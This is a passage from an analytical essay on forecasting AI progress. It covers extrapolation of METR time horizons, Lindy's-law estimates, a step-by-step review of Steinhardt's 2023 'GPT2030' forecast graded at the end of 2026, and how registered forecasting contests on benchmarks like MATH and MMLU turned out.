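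A second argument, which Thomas Kwa finds good, is that a truly general AI would have no limit on the length of its tasks. An exponential never becomes infinite, so the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially. But this depends on how the horizon is defined. METR uses the task length at which a model fails half the time, and an AI could be better than people at every length and still have a finite horizon because it failed at half of all century-long projects.

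The third argument is feedback. If AI systems speed up AI research, each generation will arrive sooner than the last.

The effect of even mild acceleration builds up over time. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months, and that each one after it takes 10% less time, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | Months for 4 doublings | Months for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 14 | 31 |
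| The same time | 16 | 56 |
| 10% more time than the last | 19 | 112 |

Four doublings take a horizon of 12 hours to about a month of work, and 14 take it to about a century. The measurements are so uncertain that the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart over the first four doublings, but by the fourteenth they differ by nearly seven years. In the first case the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months.

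In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's timelines model can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it. A forecaster looking two years ahead can largely ignore this parameter, but anyone forecasting when AI will take over all programming has to account for it.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it unreasonable to give a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements more than about 5% of the weight in a forecast. He expects feedback from AI research to produce such growth eventually, but thinks the existing data provide almost no evidence about when. He would extend an exponential and put a wide uncertainty interval around its slope.

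Hilton doubts that the general skills exist. He thinks a project of ten million working years is harder than ten separate projects of a million years each, because someone has to fit the larger project's parts together. He also argues that a model attempting tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice the compute to learn them. Exponential growth in compute would then produce plain exponential growth in the horizon.

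The evidence since Hilton wrote in 2025 mostly supports him. A constant doubling time corresponds to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if each doubling adds a fixed number of points. The index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. It is rising faster than it did before then, but the pace doesn't seem to be increasing much.

### A default rule based on a trend's age

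A forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend can still use its age to estimate how long it will last. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the median time a trend has left equals the time it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a median of about seven more years, and puts the chance of the era ending within two years at 22%.

The figure follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, and a its age. Its total length is then a/f. The trend lasts at least s more years if a/f is greater than a + s, which means f is less than a/(a + s). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,

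P(at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

Under this rule, a trend that has held for seven years has a 7/9 chance, or about 78%, of holding for at least two more. The intervals are very wide. For a trend of age a, the 80% interval for the time remaining runs from a/9 to 9a, which is nine months to 63 years for the seven-year AI trend.

The result also depends on what counts as the trend:

| Starting point | Age | Chance of two more years |
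|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute since 2010 | 16 years | 89% |
| METR's time horizons since 2019 | 7 years | 78% |
| The faster pace since spring 2024 | 2.5 years | 56% |

Alexander says to count a trend's duration from the last time it changed shape. Both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index show a change in 2024, so applying his rule consistently would give the faster pace little better than an even chance of lasting two more years. The 78% applies to rapid progress defined more loosely, at either the earlier or the faster pace.

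Applying the rule to an earlier date gives a small test. At the start of 2024, METR's data went back five years, so the rule gave a 5/7 chance, or 71%, that the slope would last two more years. The slope got steeper within the year. This doesn't mean the rule failed, since something with a 29% chance happens fairly often. But the rule doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down, and people who cite it usually have only a slowdown in mind.

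The rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, which is doubtful. Its median forecast is too low in the first half of that life and too high in the second, so it works on average for someone who checks at random moments. But people take an interest in a trend once it has produced something impressive, and an exponential produces most of its growth near the end. The present is therefore more likely to be late in the trend's life, and the rule is more likely to be too optimistic. Knowledge of a trend's causes should count for more than either consideration. Alexander intends his rule only for people who distrust every explicit model of AI progress, and he accepts that an engineer who understood jet engines could have predicted the limit on airspeed.

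### The speedup after 2024

A forecaster extending the trend from the end of 2026 first has to decide whether the faster pace that began in 2024 is permanent. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. If it returns at once to doubling every seven months, it will grow only about 11-fold.

Hilton expects the faster pace to be temporary, because reinforcement learning was growing from a small base. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute and its share grows tenfold a year, it will use all of that compute after two years. From then on, it can grow only as fast as total training compute does. Reinforcement learning would then be one of a series of S-curves, like those behind progress in computer chips. Another might follow, but Hilton says the shape of this one doesn't show how often new ones come.

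Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, also thinks developers may be scaling up expensive new methods from a low base. He adds that the capability index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. If so, AI's help with research didn't cause the speedup, which removes one reason to expect the speedup to continue or grow.

The dates don't fit the reinforcement-learning explanation perfectly either. Epoch AI estimates that the break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Tomas Korenblit fitted a bent line to METR's data and also found a break in early 2024, though he called the bent line's advantage over a straight one "a lean, not a clear win". With so few models, such fits can easily be wrong by several months. If they are right, something else was already speeding up progress.

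By September 2026 there was little sign that progress had slowed to its earlier pace. Before the break, the capability index rose by the equivalent of 8 to 10 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150. If the index had returned to the old rate when GPT-5 came out, the best model thirteen months later would have scored about 160, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This rules out an early, complete return to the old rate, but not the return in 2027 that *METR Time Horizons* forecasts. One of the post's readers thought METR's 80% horizons had already gone back to their earlier slope after o3, but these are less reliable than the 50% horizons.

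A one-time gain would also have a lasting effect. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years at the faster pace produce about ten times the horizon that two years at the old pace would have. If progress then slows to the old rate, models stay about two years ahead of the old trend line rather than falling back to it.

Farmer and Lafond found that, across technologies, forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they could test. That is a reason to give some weight to the older slope, even though recent models have improved faster than it predicts. A reasonable middle case seems to be that the fast pace lasts one more year and the old pace then returns, which would increase the horizon about 26-fold in two years.

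### Whether a line needs a cause

A trend line can predict well even if the forecaster can't explain why it should continue, though some critics disagree. Farmer and Lafond's method used no causal information, and its errors were about the size they could calculate in advance. Causal knowledge doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, even though the experts who made them presumably knew a good deal about reactors. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also says that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone, though it calls this a best guess.

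Erdil's objection is narrower: extrapolation misleads people about which tasks AI will do next. In an influential 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would automate only work for which a programmer could write explicit rules, because software worked that way at the time. Within a decade, deep learning had made the assumption obsolete. They had expected computers to keep doing the same kind of task, and a better estimate of the rate of progress wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

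Erdil would reason instead from what the human brain needs. He puts its computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Developers can already match that and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while the AI field has used perhaps 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the number of operations needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between these two. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, the field will cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, but argues that the true figure is significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

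Unlike a trend line, this calculation can give an estimate for tasks on which AI has no record. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and it still needs a trend, because the thousandfold growth comes from extending a line through computing power. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which Erdil cites as the best-known example of his method, was also made by extending a line through computing power. Reasoning from causes still involves extrapolation, but of a quantity that may be easier to forecast.

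Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030 similarly extend benchmark scores, but only after Epoch checked that compute, which it names as the main cause of their rise, can keep growing. This answers much of the objection, because it gives a reason to expect the trend to continue and a condition for abandoning the forecast. Compute growth may slow after 2028. If it does, a forecast based on time alone will keep rising at the old rate, as Moore's law would, while one based on compute will flatten, as Wright's law would.

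## A worked forecast: Steinhardt's picture of language models in 2030

Most forecasts of AI extend one quantity at a time. To describe a whole AI system, a forecaster has to extend several and combine them, as Steinhardt did on 7 June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *What will GPT 2030 look like?* he describes "GPT2030", a hypothetical system with the abilities, speed and computing resources he would expect of large language models in 2030. He drew on scaling laws, projections of compute and data, recent gains on benchmarks, and measurements of how fast existing models produced text. He gives GPT2030 five main properties:

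| Property | Median forecast for 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at designing proteins | |
| Speed | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Copies | Enough compute for 1.8 million years of human work | 0.4 to 10 million years |
| Shared learning | 2,500 human years of learning in one day | |
| Kinds of data | Text and images, and possibly molecular structures, network traffic or brain scans | |

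These are his median forecasts. Each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so he gave the outcome only a 50% chance of falling inside it.

Steinhardt also expected that GPT2030 would be worse than people at some tasks, would have to wait for the results of real-world experiments, and would need supervision. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, but his "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or correct it.

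### How many copies a developer could run

A developer that has just trained a model can use the same computers to run copies of it. Steinhardt therefore asks how much work a model could do with as much compute as its training took.

He starts with GPT-3, whose training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. One forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same compute could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. He assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. A person thinking nonstop at that rate would need 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years, to get through that many tokens. That equals about 15,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

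Steinhardt puts training compute in 2030 at 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between a projection of 4.7 × 10²⁸ based on over 500 existing models and a forecast of 2.3 × 10²⁷ from the forecasting site Metaculus.

The amount of work doesn't grow by 33,000 times, because a larger model also costs more to run. Training takes about 6ND operations and producing a token takes about 2N, so the compute used in training is enough to produce

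6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens, or three times as many as the model trained on. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which takes the 3,400 years to about 620,000. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for its compute and so trained on only a quarter of the ideal amount of text. Correcting for this gives about 2.5 million years. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter leads to a similar answer: a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens, enough for 2.1 million years.

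Steinhardt then allows for a shortage of text. If developers could use only high-quality writing, their datasets would grow about 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If they generated new text and kept only part of it, training would take more compute relative to running the model, and the multiple would rise to about 300. He expects a multiple between 12 and 200, with a central estimate of 100, and concludes that the model could do 1.8 million years of work. But 3,400 × 4 × 100 is only 1.36 million. He doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

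He adds that at five times human speed, GPT2030 could finish this work in 2.4 months. This holds only if the training run also took about 2.4 months or the developer has since acquired more computers, because running each copy faster doesn't create extra compute. If training took 1.2 years, the longest he considers, the same computers would need 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work.

The forecast for shared learning comes partly from the same calculation. Spreading 1.8 million years of work over 1.2 years gives 1.5 million copies at human speed, which Steinhardt rounds down to a million. Each copy learns for a day and passes on what it learned by updating the parameters they all share. A million days is about 2,700 years, which he rounds to 2,500. He also gets a million copies from the number of users. In January 2023, 13 million people a day used ChatGPT for perhaps a few minutes each,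 which he puts at 50,000 person-days of text. He thought a future version could plausibly have 20 times as many users, which would bring the total to a million person-days each day.

Anyone can inspect these steps and replace the ones they disagree with. For example, Holden Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that the compute needed to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies of it for a year. He assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 100 times larger than Steinhardt's. By Steinhardt's square-root rule, that would allow only ten times as much work as Steinhardt forecast, or 18 million years.

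But a chain of estimates can go badly wrong because its errors multiply. If three of the estimates could each be off by a factor of 3, the result would typically be off by a factor of about 7 if the errors were independent, and by 27 if they were all in the same direction. An error in training compute matters less because of the square root, so a tenfold error there changes the number of years only about threefold.

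### How fast each copy would think

The figure of 380 words a minute for human thought is one of the least certain parts of the forecast. It comes from a study that distinguished the short fragments in which people think from the full sentences those fragments stand for. If we count the full sentences, people think at about 4,200 words a minute. GPT2030 would then think at less than half human speed, and its 1.8 million years of work would shrink to about 160,000. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to how fast people read and listen.

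In April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, roughly human speed, and GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Larger models would be slower, while better chips and software would make them faster. After spending more than ten hours on the data, Steinhardt was still very uncertain which effect would be larger. He settled on five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, because he thought going faster would bring little practical benefit. This estimate is a judgement about what users will want rather than an extended trend.

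He also argued that developers could run fewer copies of a model, each at a higher speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read its share of the model's parameters from memory. If the developer splits the model's large tables of parameters into pieces k times smaller in each direction, each chip has k² times less to read, so the model can run k² times faster. But each chip then does k times less arithmetic for every parameter it reads, so more of its capacity goes unused and its total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, each copy runs 25 times faster, so a copy that worked at 5 times human speed would work at 125 times human speed.

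Steinhardt originally calculated that this would allow 360,000 agents to do a year's work each in three days. But with k = 5, one fast copy replaces k³ = 125 ordinary ones, so 1.8 million copies would become 14,400. The original figure would have required more compute than the 1.8 million copies use. The researcher Tom Davidson could find the mistake only because Steinhardt had shown his working, and Steinhardt agreed to fix it.

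### The forecast at the end of 2026

About half the time between the forecast and 2030 has now passed. These grades compare the evidence so far with what Steinhardt expected by 2030:

| Part of the forecast | Grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early |
| Hacking | Early |
| Coding | Early on well-specified problems |
| Number of copies | Early |
| Training compute | On track |
| Speed | On track |
| Trading copies for speed | Late |
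| Shared learning | Not yet checkable |
| Unusual kinds of data | Not yet checkable |
| Several days of work without correction | On track for well-defined tasks |

**Mathematics.** Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. He proposed testing this by giving five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the model and to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. He gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would prove more of them than the median professor and be faster than the median on those it proved. That test has no published result, but other evidence suggests that models are well ahead of his schedule. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. However, FrontierMath checks only final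 answers, and a model can reach a correct answer without being able to prove it.

In 2023 an AI researcher who posts as Xuan objected that transformers learn shortcuts instead of general methods, and that more data and compute wouldn't fix this. Xuan accepted that models would get faster and that developers would run many copies of them, but not that the models would become superhuman. The results in mathematics count against that conclusion, but they don't show that Xuan was wrong about transformers trained with 2023 methods, because developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning.

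Steinhardt expected hacking to improve quickly because a model can test whether an attack worked. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's successor meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. Both results come from the developer, but they far exceed what GPT-4 could do.

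The best models can solve most well-specified programming problems, but they do less well on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. The models started from the 78th record in a public project where volunteers compete at the same task, and each run could spend up to $10,000. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by only about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimates that a person achieves 1% for about $2,500. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. This fits Steinhardt's view of machine-learning research in 2030, in which GPT2030 runs experiments and writes them up while people choose the direction and judge the results, though newer models might do better on the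 test.

A reader of the essay pointed out that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, its predecessor in 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so GPT2030's abilities should arrive before 2030. Steinhardt's method calls for considering possible speedups, but his forecast doesn't include this one. The early results in mathematics and hacking fit the reader's argument, but developers' new training methods could explain them equally well.

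The closest outside check on the number of copies is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Epoch estimated 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day based on OpenAI's chips, and 20 trillion based on about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages plus business use. Its median estimate was 19 trillion. If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, that equals 26 million people thinking around the clock.

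However, a token from a model may be worth less than a token of human thought. On a programming task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, while a person thinking at Steinhardt's rate would use 30,000. Taking both comparisons into account, Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers doing eight-hour days, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. That equals about 2.3 million copies running around the clock, compared with the 1.5 million that Steinhardt's method gives for 2030. OpenAI had therefore probably reached his figure about five years early, although the low end of the interval is far below it. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both assume that people think at 380 words a minute. If Epoch AI had instead divided OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's, it would have found only about 100,000 workers.

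The capacity to run agents has kept growing since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Steinhardt's median was probably too low because he expected models to become much larger. His calculation implies about 9 trillion parameters by 2030, some 50 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses only 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, and GPT-3 used 175 billion. The compute needed per token has therefore hardly changed since GPT-3, while training compute has grown enormously. If compute per token stayed at this level, the compute from a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough for 110 million years of work, about 60 times his median. But the latest flagship models may be larger, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a price of $40 per million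 output tokens, compared with the $10 that Epoch AI used for GPT-5.

Training compute has to grow about 2.8-fold a year to get from GPT-3's level in 2020 to 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. At that rate, the largest run would use about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest known run, for Grok 4, had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Epoch AI. From there, growth of 1.8-fold a year would reach 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2030.

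Growth may well slow, though. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks the overall trend could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers are also using much of their compute to test training methods before they commit to a large run. The data are weak too. For example, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative.

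**Speed.** Models reached Steinhardt's median speed within months, at least for a while. According to tracking data kept by the researcher Fabien Roger, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release, six times human speed, and later slowed to about 1,200. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes a 2026 setup in which a provider could choose any speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second for each user, which is 3 to 31 times human speed.

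Steinhardt's reason for choosing five times human speed looks weaker now. He thought users would gain little from anything faster, but models now reason at length before answering and work through long tasks on their own, so faster output saves users a lot of waiting.

Running fewer copies of a model at higher speed has reduced total output much more than Steinhardt expected. By his rule, doubling the cost per token quadruples the speed, so running a model ten times faster should cut each chip's output about threefold. In the SemiAnalysis setup, it cut output 30-fold, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains why. The chips have to exchange results repeatedly while they produce each token, and on a common eight-chip machine each exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, however little data they send. Splitting the model into smaller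 pieces shortens the calculation but not this delay. Without the delay, Steinhardt's rule would hold. To run at 125 times human speed, a model would have to produce about 1,040 tokens a second, which Steinhardt expected to cost only five times as much per token as running at normal speed.

OpenAI probably already runs enough copies for the learning forecast, but that doesn't show that the copies could learn 2,500 years' worth in a day. One reader objected that a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge and follows long lines of thought, while a chatbot only answers the questions it gets. Its users also tend to ask about things they expect it to do well. If that's right, the number of human-equivalent years is a poor guide to how much the model would learn.

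Steinhardt expected developers to train on unusual data because it would be commercially useful and they were running out of text. Developers rarely publish what their training data contain, so outsiders can't easily check this prediction. He was less confident about robots, giving a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model could assemble a scale model of a Ferrari on its own.

**Working without correction.** Steinhardt's "several human-equivalent days" seem to be working days, since he says a model running five times faster would need oversight every several hours. METR estimates at least 16 hours, or two such days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But this is a 50% time horizon, and METR's tasks are much better defined than most jobs. METR also warns that it may not measure every new model.

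On more ordinary work, the newest models are still too unreliable to leave alone for days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

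Two readers disagreed in 2023 about what would happen once models could work reliably for a day. One thought that a model able to do this across many kinds of task would have learned general skills, and would very quickly progress to working for weeks, months and years. The other thought models would still need to check in every few days, as human employees do, because they would lose track of what their manager wanted. Models can't yet work reliably for a day across many kinds of task, so neither prediction has had a fair test.

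## What happened to forecasts registered in advance

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 cannot be checked for years, but many shorter-term forecasts of AI progress already can be. The most useful are registered forecasts, which people publish before anyone knows the outcome, along with a rule for determining it. The rule prevents forecasters from later choosing a measure that makes their forecasts look more accurate.

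### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
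|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The contestants had given almost no probability to scores on MATH and MMLU as high as the actual ones. The top score on MATH passed 50% in 2022. The contestants had expected that by 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even their forecast was too bold.

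Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty contestants could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

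But the size of the miss depended on a single day. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. When a contest uses the best score on a single date, it is hard to tell whether forecasters misjudged the pace of progress or when the next paper would appear.

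The contestants had no trend in MATH scores to extend, because only a couple of models had been tested on it when they made their forecasts. The best had scored 6.9%. They could have looked instead at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. One reader of the results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who knew of such cases might still have put the median for MATH near 13%, but would have given much more probability to scores well above it.

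### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. They tried several methods of forecasting MATH and compared the answers.

A straight line came first. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month. Another twelve months at that rate gives

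50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%

On other benchmarks, though, scores had often jumped soon after release and then risen more slowly. Steinhardt guessed that MATH scores would now rise 60% as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71%.

The group also listed improvements that researchers could make to Minerva and guessed how much each would add:

| Possible improvement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
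| Choosing better among a model's attempted answers | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematics | 5 |
| Training the underlying model on more text for its size | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 |
| Making the model larger | 2 |

These add up to 22 to 24 points. Steinhardt settled on a median gain of 21 points if a large developer tried to improve the score, which again gives 71%.

He then considered the chance that nobody would make much progress. Developers had published six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of no major paper on mathematical reasoning at 33%. After allowing for the possibilities that these two outcomes were correlated and that developers might not test new models on MATH, he gave a 12% chance of no significant progress.

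He combined all this by judgement into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast was 74%. His 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

The two routes to 71% support each other less than they seem to, because the same people guessed both the slowdown and the gains in the same hour. The forecast didn't depend much on the exact size of the slowdown. It would have been 68% at half the earlier pace and 76% at three-quarters. Leaving out the slowdown would have made it 15 points too high. Fitting the line on the logit scale, as forecasters usually do with benchmark scores, would have raised it further, to about 88%. These forecasts would have been too high because the slope came from two points, and Minerva alone accounted for nearly all of the rise between them. Extending the line meant assuming another advance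 of that size almost every year.

The resolution rule also affected the result. OpenAI researchers set the record of 69.6% by fine-tuning GPT-4. They reached about 80% by also training a second model to choose among GPT-4's answers, but this used training data that the rule didn't allow. That score would have been above Steinhardt's median but still inside his interval.

### His MMLU forecast, and a check on the reasoning

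For MMLU, Steinhardt started from a score that no model had yet achieved. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A model as good as Minerva on those and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Steinhardt expected three-quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year, which would take the score to 85%. Adding up known improvements gave only about 79%. His final median was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

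Hypermind's contestants did much worse. Their median of 72.5% was lower than the score Steinhardt had got by combining two existing models, and Google's Flan-PaLM passed their median that October with 75.2%. Extending the past rate of improvement from 67.5% would have given 82%. Their median forecast for MATH, 64.1%, was reasonable. One entrant in several of these contests thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that its display of current scores may have pulled their forecasts down.

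Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, and their sizes were plausible. However, he had overlooked that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new record-holder might lack one of the old one's advantages. OpenAI fine-tuned its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, the previous record-holder. He called his reasoning about MATH "good but not great". On MMLU, he had correctly expected the gains to come from better general models rather than from work aimed at the exams, though he slightly underestimated how much scale would help.

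Two successful forecasts can't establish that a forecaster is skilled. The review provides some further evidence of skill, because someone who had reached 73% by luck would probably have got more of the steps wrong.

### Tournaments with many questions

Forecasting errors were less one-sided across a larger set of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the Metaculus crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no bias when all the questions were pooled.

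Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. For example, one set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. But the forecasts were also overconfident. When the outcome fell below the crowd's median, it was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

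The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others superforecasters, meaning people with strong records in general forecasting. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

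| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Doing that would make the combination a 1-in-500 event by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. If the outcomes always came together, the combined probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' record is therefore consistent with one moderately unlucky judgement about language models. The superforecasters' record is harder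 to attribute to bad luck. In the tournament's opening stage they had put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, apparently because they hadn't foreseen Minerva's score.

The experts didn't do better everywhere. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
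| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts were more optimistic about technology than superforecasters on both AI and climate. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their better results on AI may reflect optimism as well as knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions.

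Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend-extending one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a similar result from a long-running study, in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

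This comparison shows that people often depart from a simple forecast without good reason, but it doesn't show how well simple forecasts work for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who predicts that nuclear weapons won't be used in the next two years will usually be right without any skill. Assuming no change would have failed badly on MATH, and the olympiad question had no smooth trend to extend, since a system either reached the gold standard or didn't.

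### The 2025 survey

In December 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results:

| Question | Latest value given | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
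| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, the code supplied with each task scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so scores can go above 1. Annualised revenue is December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

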